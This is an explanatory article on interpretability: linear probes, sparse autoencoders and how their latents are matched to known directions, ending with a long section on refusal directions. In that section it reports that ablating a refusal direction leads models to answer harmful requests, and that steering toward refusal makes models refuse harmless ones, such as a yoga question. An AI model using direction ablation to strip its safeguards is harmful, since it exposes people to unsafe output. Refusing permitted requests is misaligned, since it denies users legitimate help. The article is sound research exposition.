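# Interpretable directions found with labelled data and later matched by sparse dictionaries

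## Labelled contrasts and sparse dictionaries as two ways to find a direction

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what these numbers represent, have found that some properties correspond to a single direction in the space of the numbers, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is positive, whether the model is about to refuse a request, or what occupies a given square of a game board. They found these directions mainly by comparing the numbers for examples with different labels. Later they trained sparse autoencoders, which receive no labels, and checked whether these had learned the same directions. This check matters because people also want to use sparse autoencoders where nobody knows beforehand which directions to expect.

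### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token also has a vector that all layers share, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its own result. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

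Because reading from and writing to the activation vector are linear operations, rotating the whole space and the weight matrices to match gives a model with the same behaviour. So there is no reason to expect a single entry of the vector to mean anything by itself. A property is more likely to lie along a direction, represented by a unit vector that combines many entries. The dot product of an activation with that unit vector then measures how strongly the property is present.

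Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with the superposition hypothesis. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions but for many more that are nearly perpendicular, so a model can store more properties than it has dimensions. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere, and a change in one property also shifts the activation a little along the directions of others. This interference is also why two sensible methods can extract different directions from the same labelled data.

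### Two answers from the same labels

A made-up model with two-dimensional activations stores truth along (1, 0). A true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one adds (−1, 0). The model stores length along (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to the truth direction. A long statement adds (2, 2) and a short one adds (−2, −2). Half of the true statements and half of the false ones are long, so there are four possible activations.

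| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The difference of means is the mean activation on the true examples minus the mean on the false ones. Length averages to zero within each class, so the two means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference is (2, 0). Dividing by 2 gives (1, 0), which is exactly the direction along which the toy model stores truth.

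A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. It is usually a logistic regression, which gives an activation $x$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ of being true, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the known labels as probable as possible. If $w$ starts at zero, every example counts equally and the first step goes along the difference of means, (1, 0). The short true statement scores −1 along this direction and the long false statement scores +1, so half of the four cases are misclassified. Those errors dominate the next steps and push the second entry of $w$ below zero. The direction of $w$ eventually approaches (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the difference of means. Along it, both true activations score 1 and both false ones score −1.

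Continuous noise has the same effect. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud around its mean $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$, and both clouds have the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The ideal logistic weights are then

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

If the toy model keeps its means but each coordinate has a variance of 5 and the pair has a covariance of 4, the weights are proportional to (5, −4). They classify about 77% of examples correctly, compared with 67% for the difference of means. If the noise were equally large in every direction and uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the two methods would give the same direction.

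Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe this divergence in *The Geometry of Truth*. They therefore use the plain difference of means as the direction, and apply the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction only when they classify new examples from the same source as the training data. In their tests on LLaMA-2 models, difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and intervening with their directions affected the models' output more than intervening with those from logistic regression.

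The toy model suggests why. Researchers often test a direction by steering, which means adding it to a model's activations during a run to change the output. The vector (1, −1) is good for reading truth from an activation, but it equals 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it moves the activation towards "short" as well as towards "true".

The difference of means has its own weakness because it picks up anything correlated with the label. If three quarters of the true statements were long and only a quarter of the false ones, the class means would move to (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and their difference would tilt towards length. The remedy is a better set of examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows how hard these can be to choose, using a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may find a direction for people in general. If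 the dataset contains only names, it can't be used to distinguish "politician" from "anything political". Marks and Tegmark add negated statements to avoid a similar confusion. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and also names two closely associated places. Inserting "not" makes the statement false while the places remain associated.

### A dictionary learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from a different demand. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, and its training task is to rebuild activations out of a few parts each. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard form as

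$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

The first half, the encoder, computes one number for each hidden unit, or latent, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. In the second half, the decoder, each latent has its own vector, a column of $W_{dec}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant. The decoder vectors form the sparse dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

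Training a dictionary only to reconstruct its input accurately would not produce interpretable parts, so the training also has to favour sparsity. The three common variants do this in different ways.

- **L1 penalty.** The loss is $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the squared error plus a charge proportional to the total activation strength. The charge has a side effect. For one latent with a unit decoder vector and a true strength of $a$, the loss is smallest at $a - \lambda/2$, so the SAE systematically underestimates.
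- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone. Gao and colleagues found that this gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity.
- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has a learned threshold, below which its strength is zero and above which it passes unchanged. The penalty counts active latents and ignores their size. Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this variant.

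An SAE's encoder and decoder repeat the split between reading and writing. In the toy model, a latent for truth would need the decoder vector (1, 0), but its encoder weights would have to be (1, −1) to keep it from also responding to long false statements. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, similarly argue that encoder weights need not represent a feature cleanly and that the decoder vectors are the natural place to look for one. Steering with an SAE also uses the decoder vectors. The experimenter clamps latent $f$ to a chosen strength $\alpha$, rebuilds the activation and adds back the original reconstruction error. This is equivalent to adding $(\alpha - z_f)$ times the latent's decoder vector to the original activation, where $z_f$ is the latent's original strength.

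A sparse dictionary is not guaranteed to include the truth latent, though. Suppose two dictionaries for the toy model each have four latents with unit decoder vectors. One has latents for true, false, long and short. The other has a latent for each combination, such as "true and long". Both can rebuild all four activations perfectly. The first uses two active latents per statement, with an average total strength of 3.8, while the second uses one, with an average of 2.9. The second is therefore better by each of the sparsity rules above, even though it contains no direction for truth. Real models have too many properties for a dictionary to hold every combination, but the example shows that choosing the sparser dictionary does not guarantee latents that match human concepts.

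The latents of a trained SAE also have no names, because training uses no labels. Templeton and colleagues refer to one of theirs as 34M/31164353. People described it as "Golden Gate Bridge" only after looking at the texts on which it was most active. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the description fitted such texts, and they checked whether raising the latent's strength changed the output accordingly. Labelled data can also help with naming. Jørgensen and Hansen, who think of an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, named latents by comparing their activity with the tags on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites.

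### Concept first or direction first

A labelled method starts with a known concept. To find a direction for refusal, for example, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests and computes the difference in the model's activations between the two sets. A sparse dictionary produces thousands or millions of directions, and a researcher then has to recognise the concept in one of them. In principle, a dictionary can therefore contain properties that nobody had thought to look for, though researchers may also fail to spot a known property in it.

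Some methods use no truth labels but still depend on the researcher choosing truth in advance, so the use of labels does not exactly separate the two approaches. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a probing method of this kind. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and finds a direction along which the two members lie far apart, without using labels for which one is true. The researcher has chosen truth by building pairs that differ in it. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation and ignores labels, and true statements separated from false ones in the first two components. They had constructed the datasets so that little else varied. When an SAE is trained on ordinary text, the data have not been constructed to isolate truth in this way.

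For refusal, the two lines of work appeared within a month of each other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues posted their finding on 27 April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Templeton and colleagues published the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries 24 days later, on 21 May, and the full refusal paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed on 17 June. Both built on earlier work. Arditi and colleagues credit earlier groups with finding directions for harmfulness and for refusal in multiple-choice answers, both in 2023, and Anthropic's researchers had trained an SAE on a one-layer model eight months before the Sonnet work.

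Later in 2024, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (neverix and colleagues, 2024) and *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 7 November 2024) searched dictionaries for the refusal direction itself. Researchers have used labelled data to find directions for sentiment and board positions for longer than for refusal. The table lists early landmarks for each property. For truth and sentiment in particular, the dictionary column lists first attempts to find the property more than proven matches.

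| Property | Found with labelled data | Looked for in a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2023 for related directions; April 2024 for the single direction of Arditi and colleagues | By November 2024, neverix and colleagues and Kissane and colleagues |
| Truth | 2023, Marks and Tegmark and several earlier probes | 2024, a latent tracking correct answers in neverix and colleagues |
| Sentiment | 2017 in a recurrent network; 2023 in transformers | June 2024, as one of the features Gao and colleagues expected a good dictionary to hold |
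| Board positions | 2022 and 2023, in a model trained on the game Othello | 2024, in Othello and chess models |

In all four rows the labelled work is older, and the people who searched the dictionaries knew what they were looking for. For example, Kissane and colleagues first computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then looked for the latents closest to it. Their search for a refusal latent therefore used labels, even though the SAE was trained without them.

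## How a dictionary latent is matched to a known direction

The simplest test for a match compares directions. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues computed the cosine between the refusal direction and every decoder vector, and kept the highest. For a known direction $r$ and decoder vectors $d_1, \dots, d_N$, the score is

$$\max_i \frac{r \cdot d_i}{\|r\|\,\|d_i\|}.$$

A score of 1 means that some latent adds exactly the known direction when it is active. The score takes little compute, but it ignores the encoder, so it does not measure when the latent is active. The dictionary with one latent per combination, from the toy model of truth and length, shows how this can mislead. Its decoder vector for "true and long" is (3, 2)/√13, which has a cosine of 0.83 with the truth direction (1, 0), yet the latent is inactive on every short true statement. The latent for "true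 and short" has a cosine of −0.45, so by this test it looks more like a latent for falsehood.

### How high a cosine chance alone produces

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine with a random direction averages $1/d$. For $d$ = 1,024, the typical cosine is about 1/32, or 0.03.

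A dictionary offers many chances to do better. Multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, the cosine with a random vector roughly follows a standard normal distribution, whose probability of exceeding $t$ falls off approximately as $e^{-t^2/2}$. The best of $N$ independent tries lies near the point where $N e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, which gives

$$\cos_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}.$$

Kissane and colleagues used dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a model whose activations have 1,024 entries. Since $\ln N$ is about 10.4, the approximation gives a cosine of about 0.14 between a given direction and the best of that many random vectors, slightly above the typical value of 0.13. A cosine of 0.15 would therefore not be evidence of a match, but 0.5 can't be luck of this kind. A dictionary a thousand times wider would raise the chance level only to 0.18.

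The chance level is higher when the search covers all pairs in a set. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that, for the closest pair among $n$ random unit vectors in $p$ dimensions, $p\cos^2$ is near $4 \ln n$. The cosine is then about 0.20 here, √2 times the level for a single direction.

All of this assumes that every direction is equally likely, and real activations are not spread so evenly. A standard measure of their unevenness is the participation ratio,

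$$PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the activations along their principal axes. It equals $d$ if the variance is the same along every axis, and 1 if all of it lies along one. For random vectors with an uneven spread, the participation ratio roughly takes the place of the dimension in the chance calculation. Suppose that 1,023 coordinates have a variance of 1 and one coordinate has a variance of 1,024. The participation ratio falls from 1,024 to 4, and the typical cosine between two random vectors rises from 0.03 to more than 0.3.

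Transformers have such coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces the cosine similarity between any two tokens mostly to a few "rogue" dimensions. In small transformers whose activations have 768 entries, Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured a participation ratio of roughly ten in the middle of the network and seventy or more at the last layer. With 70 in place of $d$, the best of 32,768 random vectors would reach a cosine similarity of about 0.54. With ten, the approximation fails because it gives a value above 1, but an exact calculation for ten evenly spread dimensions gives about 0.92. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also shows a broad range of cosines between random vectors in 16 dimensions.

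These chance levels are probably too high for an SAE. Its decoder vectors are not random draws from the activations, and some of them point along axes with little variance. A difference of means also cancels any offset that all activations share. It is safest to measure the chance level in each case by drawing random vectors with the same covariance as the activations and finding their best cosine with the known direction.

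### Probes on one latent or a few

Other tests use labelled text instead of geometry. Gao and colleagues fit a logistic regression to each latent separately and keep the one with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big].$$

Here $y$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $z_i$ is the latent's value before the activation function. Gao and colleagues ran this test on 61 classification tasks. Because the test uses the pre-activation value, a latent can score well on inputs where TopK would set it to zero and it would add nothing to the reconstruction. They point out another weakness, that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

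Searching many latents can also turn up a high correlation by chance. Over $n$ examples, the correlation between a label and an unrelated latent behaves like the cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions. With 100 labelled examples and 32,768 independent latents, the best correlation would be around 0.4 even if no latent were related to the label. Choosing the latent on one set of examples and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

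A k-sparse probe may use up to $k$ units. Finding the best set of $k$ is computationally intractable in general, so Gurnee and colleagues, who worked with neurons, first filtered the units by how far their means differed between the two classes. Their main score combines precision, the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct, with recall, here the share of positive examples that it catches:

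$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Low precision with high recall suggests that the units represent something broader than the label, or several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French. In the toy dictionary, "true and long" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A probe with $k$ = 2 can also use "true and short", which lets it classify every statement correctly.

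A jump in probe accuracy between $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 2 is thus a sign of feature splitting, or of feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one already represents its content. As $k$ grows, the probe's accuracy depends more on the labels. With enough latents, the probe can use the labels to construct a new direction, much as an ordinary probe does from raw activations, and its accuracy is then weak evidence that the dictionary contains the concept.

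### Rebuilding the direction from decoder vectors

For a property spread over several latents, a researcher can also ask how well their decoder vectors rebuild the known direction together. Kissane and colleagues took $k$ latents, fitted coefficients $c_i$ by linear regression, and reported the relative error

$$\frac{\|r-\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i d_i\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

A low error is only informative when $k$ is small, since any $d$ independent vectors can rebuild every direction in a $d$-dimensional space. The two toy latents for true statements rebuild the truth direction exactly, as ½(3, 2) + ½(−1, −2) = (1, 0), but any two latents that are not parallel could do the same. Choosing the best-aligned vectors from a large set also lowers the error well before $k$ reaches $d$. In 1,024 dimensions, 32 random vectors account for about 3% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction, while the 32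 best-aligned of 32,768 random vectors account for a little under 30%.

Choosing latents by feeding the difference of means to the SAE's encoder and seeing which become active does not work. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They computed a difference of means for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B and passed it through a Gemma Scope dictionary.

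The first problem is that a difference vector is much shorter than the full activations to which the encoder's bias was fitted, so the bias largely determines which latents activate. When Mayne and colleagues entered a vector of zeros, four of the five most active latents were the same as for the corrigibility vector. The top latent had a strength of 89 for the zero vector and 95 for the corrigibility vector.

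Scaling the vector up does not solve this, because the encoder's biases offset components that are present in activations for every prompt. On random text, activations are strongly negative along the direction of that top latent, and a bias of 86 brings the total back to about zero. Subtracting one mean from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

The encoder also can't output negative strengths, so it can't directly represent anything stronger in the negative examples, which enters the difference with a minus sign. Of the latents that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. Some of these negative contributions appear instead as positive activations of other latents. One latent was strongly active on the negative prompts only, and its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of another latent that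 was rarely active on either set. The difference vector activated this second latent, which would suggest a quite different interpretation.

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting afterwards. Kissane and colleagues ranked their latents in just this way. The decoder is linear, so its constant cancels and the direction becomes

$$r = \sum_i (\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-})\,d_i + (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-}),$$

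where $\bar z_i$ is a latent's mean strength on each set and $\bar e$ is the mean reconstruction error. Coefficients can now be negative, and the encoder only receives ordinary activations. The price is a second reconstruction error, and part of the known direction may lie in the difference between the two errors, where no latent accounts for it.

### Comparing the effects of interventions

None of these tests establishes that the latent affects the model's behaviour as the known direction does. To test that, researchers intervene with each in turn. Kissane and colleagues used ablation, which replaces each activation $x$ with

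$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

at every layer and token, so that nothing remains along the unit vector $\hat d$. They then compared how often the model still refused harmful requests. Similar effects don't prove that two directions are the same, though. Removing the model's recognition of harm and removing its tendency to refuse could both produce compliance. A damaged model may also stop refusing, and Kissane and colleagues read some of the outputs to check for this.

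It would be convenient if probe scores could stand in for interventions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that in general they cannot. If $F$ is the model's output as a function of its activations $H$, a small edit $\Delta$ changes the output on average by about

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)].$$

Recorded activations provide information about $F$ only along the directions in which they vary. Adding to $F$ a linear term along a direction in which they do not vary would leave every correlation, class mean and probe score unchanged, but it could change the effect of steering along that direction to any value. Researchers with access to the model's weights can get the missing information by computing the gradient $\nabla F$.

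Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but their broader results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of change for 91–97% of single-latent ablations that had an effect. Linear probes predicted it correctly for 17–35%. The probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a latent that is active only at earlier tokens, which may help explain why their rate was below one half.

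### Random and supervised dictionaries as yardsticks

A score is easier to judge beside the scores of a dictionary that should fail and one that should succeed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries that should fail. They began with synthetic data with known features. They drew 3,200 random feature vectors in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them, with some features far more frequent than others. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, aiming for 20 to be active at a time, and looked for the decoder vector closest to each true feature.

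All four SAE types reached about 71% explained variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all from the most frequent ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit across a batch of tokens, found 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8. As in the toy model, an SAE could reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions. The synthetic features were independent, unlike those of a real model. TopK's advantage did not carry over to the tests on real activations.

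For those tests, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with part of each SAE frozen at random values. At layer 12 of Gemma, a probe on the single best latent reached an accuracy of 0.69 with a frozen random decoder, against 0.72 for a fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. That decoder's random vectors had the same covariance as real activations. With uniformly random vectors, the accuracy was 0.67. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with a label whatever their directions are, so a one-latent probe score near 0.7 is poor evidence of a match. The gap was wider at layer 19, where the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the best baseline 0.76.

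The difference was clearer on an intervention test, which measures whether one fact about an entity can be edited while others stay intact. The trained dictionary scored 0.72 and the one with the frozen decoder about 0.55. Another baseline scored 0.73, but its decoder vectors were not fully random. They started random and could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction starts at a cosine of about 0.1 with it, and a 37-degree turn could raise that to nearly 0.7.

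At the other end of the scale, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used labels to build a dictionary that a good SAE should be able to equal. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three attributes determine such a sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. For each value of an attribute, the supervised dictionary has one vector. For "Mary" as the name to come, for instance, it is

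$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{next name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

the mean activation on those sentences minus the overall mean. Adding $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ to an activation should then change the expected name and nothing else. The test is how often the edited model predicts the same word as it does with an activation taken from a sentence that really has the other name.

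To test SAEs fairly, Makelov and colleagues did not require any latent to point along a supervised vector. They allowed two changes per edit, normally removing one latent and adding another, and chose the latents either by F1 score or by how close the edit brought the activation to its target. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an SAE with one latent per combination of attributes, like the second toy dictionary, could otherwise pass by replacing the whole activation.

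Standard ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK and gated SAEs (the latter compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly) were competitive with it. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse, so the test separates learned directions from random ones. However, the good results come from SAEs trained on the same kind of templated sentence. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text performed worse still. Someone must also identify the relevant attributes first, so the method cannot test a dictionary on concepts nobody has thought of.

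### How the researcher found the latent

The same latent with the same scores can support different conclusions depending on how a researcher found it. They may have noticed it without using labels or a known direction, while reading descriptions of various latents or texts that activate them. They may have used labels to pick it, for example because it was more active on harmful than on harmless requests. Or they may have picked it because its decoder vector was the most similar to a direction they already had.

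Picking a latent by its similarity to the known direction shows that the dictionary contains something near that direction. Picking one with labelled data shows that it responds to the concept, which is useful if nobody has computed a direction yet, but the researcher must already have the concept in mind. Only a latent that someone noticed without the direction or labels shows that the dictionary would have led a person to the concept, and this test is much harder to pass. If one latent in 32,768 represents refusal, a researcher who reads about 200 at random has a 0.6% chance of seeing it. Automated descriptions can cover the whole dictionary, but someone must still recognise the important description among thousands.

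The two guided searches can pick different latents. Kissane and colleagues trained a dictionary on web text and chose a latent for steering by its cosine with the refusal direction, but a different latent had the largest mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. If both searches use the same examples, some agreement is expected, because the latent with the largest mean difference is also the largest single term in the sum that makes up $r$, so its decoder vector tends to lie near $r$. A test on new prompts or an intervention gives more independent support for a match.

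Even a latent found unaided may be specific to one training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares dictionaries that differ only in the random seed for their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on activations from one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

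## Refusal: a difference of means, then dictionary latents

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse some requests, usually with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". These phrases make refusals easy to count, so researchers can quickly test whether changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses. When they began to search sparse dictionaries for refusal latents, they could compare them with a direction that had already been found with labelled data and had a well-tested effect.

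### One direction in each of thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues computed this direction from 128 harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from a general collection. They recorded activations at the chat-format tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. They computed a difference of means for each combination of layer and token, tested all of these candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least. Because they chose it for its effect on behaviour, the refusal direction is not necessarily the difference of means that best separates the two sets of activations.

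Arditi and colleagues repeated this for 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When they removed the direction from the activations, refusal rates fell and the models gave answers that a separate classifier rated as unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga, but with the direction added it declined because yoga "can be dangerous". Together, these two effects show that the direction influences refusal rather than merely correlating with it.

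Removing the direction had little other effect. In the largest model of each family, scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a fourth, TruthfulQA, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

It's less clear what the direction represents. In the training examples, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses, so the difference of means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal, and interventions don't fully separate them either. Arditi and colleagues say that "refusal direction" is a functional description and that the direction could instead represent "harm" or "danger". A dictionary that split the direction into parts could help settle this.

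### One model and two training sets

Kissane and colleagues found that how well a dictionary represented the refusal direction depended heavily on its training text. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of text, using identical settings. One used the Pile, which is largely web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers put the Pile text into the model's chat format so that both SAEs would learn from activations on the chat markers.

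The two SAEs differed modestly on the usual quality measures. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance with 57 active latents per token, while the web-text SAE explained 75% with 75 active latents. On web text, the chat SAE explained 74% of the variance and the web-text SAE explained 81%.

The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues rebuilt it from the decoder vectors of the latents whose mean activation differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the direction more accurately than a single latent from the chat SAE. The relative error of a one-latent reconstruction is $1-\cos^2$, where the cosine is between the latent's decoder vector and the direction, so the chat latent must have been fairly well aligned with the direction. The highest cosine between any one latent and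 the direction was also much higher in the chat SAE.

The top latents were also easier to interpret in the chat dictionary. Two of its top three were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third, which had a negative coefficient, was active at the end of harmless ones. In the web-text dictionary, the first was often active at the end of the assistant's replies and the second on line breaks, frequently in text about chemistry. Only the third, which was active after harmless instructions, was obviously related to the task. The web-text latent with the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction was not among these three. It was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred, and Kissane and colleagues describe it as a coarse latent for references to harm.

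They think that the cause is frequency. Many web pages mention harm, but few contain a harmful instruction to an assistant. The SAE's loss gives a rough idea of why this matters. If a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $a$, and its decoder vector has length 1, losing it raises the mean squared error by about

$$p\,a^2,$$

provided no other latent makes up for the loss. Suppose a latent for commas has a strength of 1 on one token in 20. It is then worth 0.05. A refusal latent with a strength of 10 on one token in a million is worth only 0.0001, so training will favour the comma latent if there isn't room for both. If refusals occur at one token in a thousand, as they might in chat data, the refusal latent is worth 0.1 and the order is reversed. The numbers are invented, but they show how a dictionary can reconstruct most text well and still lack a direction that strongly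 affects behaviour.

Two more SAEs, trained on the Qwen base model, helped separate the effect of the training text from that of the model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and its best latent was also closer to that direction. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base model or the chat model.

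Removing the chat latent's decoder direction also reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions, by slightly more than removing the labelled direction did. Removing the web-text latent's direction was less effective. Kissane and colleagues did not measure how harmful the answers were or whether the model's other abilities changed.

This is a close match in both geometry and effect, but Kissane and colleagues relied heavily on the known direction and labelled instructions to find the latent, though in the chat dictionary both criteria led to the same one. They also warn that they studied one small model and trained only one standard ReLU SAE on each dataset. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds can learn different latents, so some of the gap could come from the particular training runs. Wider dictionaries might contain a refusal latent even when trained on web text.

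### Refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini

neverix and colleagues searched for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They didn't calculate a difference of means to get the known direction. Someone else had already published a copy of the model with refusal largely removed, and they estimated the direction from the difference between the two sets of weights. They call this method "a bit questionable", but the direction did affect refusal.

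Next, neverix and colleagues rebuilt the direction from a few decoder vectors using gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds latents one at a time according to how well they fit the part of the direction not yet reconstructed. When limited to two latents, the algorithm chose two that they interpret as related to refusal, one of which was more active on apologies. They also encoded harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracted the average latent activations, and the same two latents showed the largest differences. This agreement is useful because the second method used labelled prompts instead of the direction from the weights.

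Removing the two-latent reconstruction reduced refusal more effectively than removing the original direction. Competing with the known direction took two latents here, whereas Kissane and colleagues needed only one. The training text may help explain why both searches succeeded, since neverix and colleagues trained their SAEs on instruction data and text generated by Phi-3 itself.

However, the result is fragile. Using four latents worked best overall, and performance declined with more or fewer. neverix and colleagues tested on only 100 samples with one safety classifier, and they reported the layer and SAE that gave the best reconstruction out of several they had trained. The search was also guided from the start by a direction already known to control refusal.

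In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used less guidance on the same model. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents and gave Phi-3 Mini a single prompt that it was sure to refuse, a request for instructions to make an incendiary weapon. Fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. O'Brien and colleagues raised the strength of each one in turn and measured the effect on 250 questions from WildGuard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts. Five latents increased refusals, and the team chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

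O'Brien and colleagues collected candidate latents without using contrasting prompts or a known direction. They still had to choose a prompt that would produce a refusal, so the search began with the concept of refusal. They used labels only when testing the candidates' effects on behaviour, with questions whose safety labels were known. The tests established a match in function without requiring any latent to point along a particular direction.

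To make the model safer, they steered it towards refusal by fixing the chosen latent at a strength of 10 or 12 on every token. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The table gives all results as percentages.

| | No steering | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
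| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| MMLU, knowledge questions answered correctly | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
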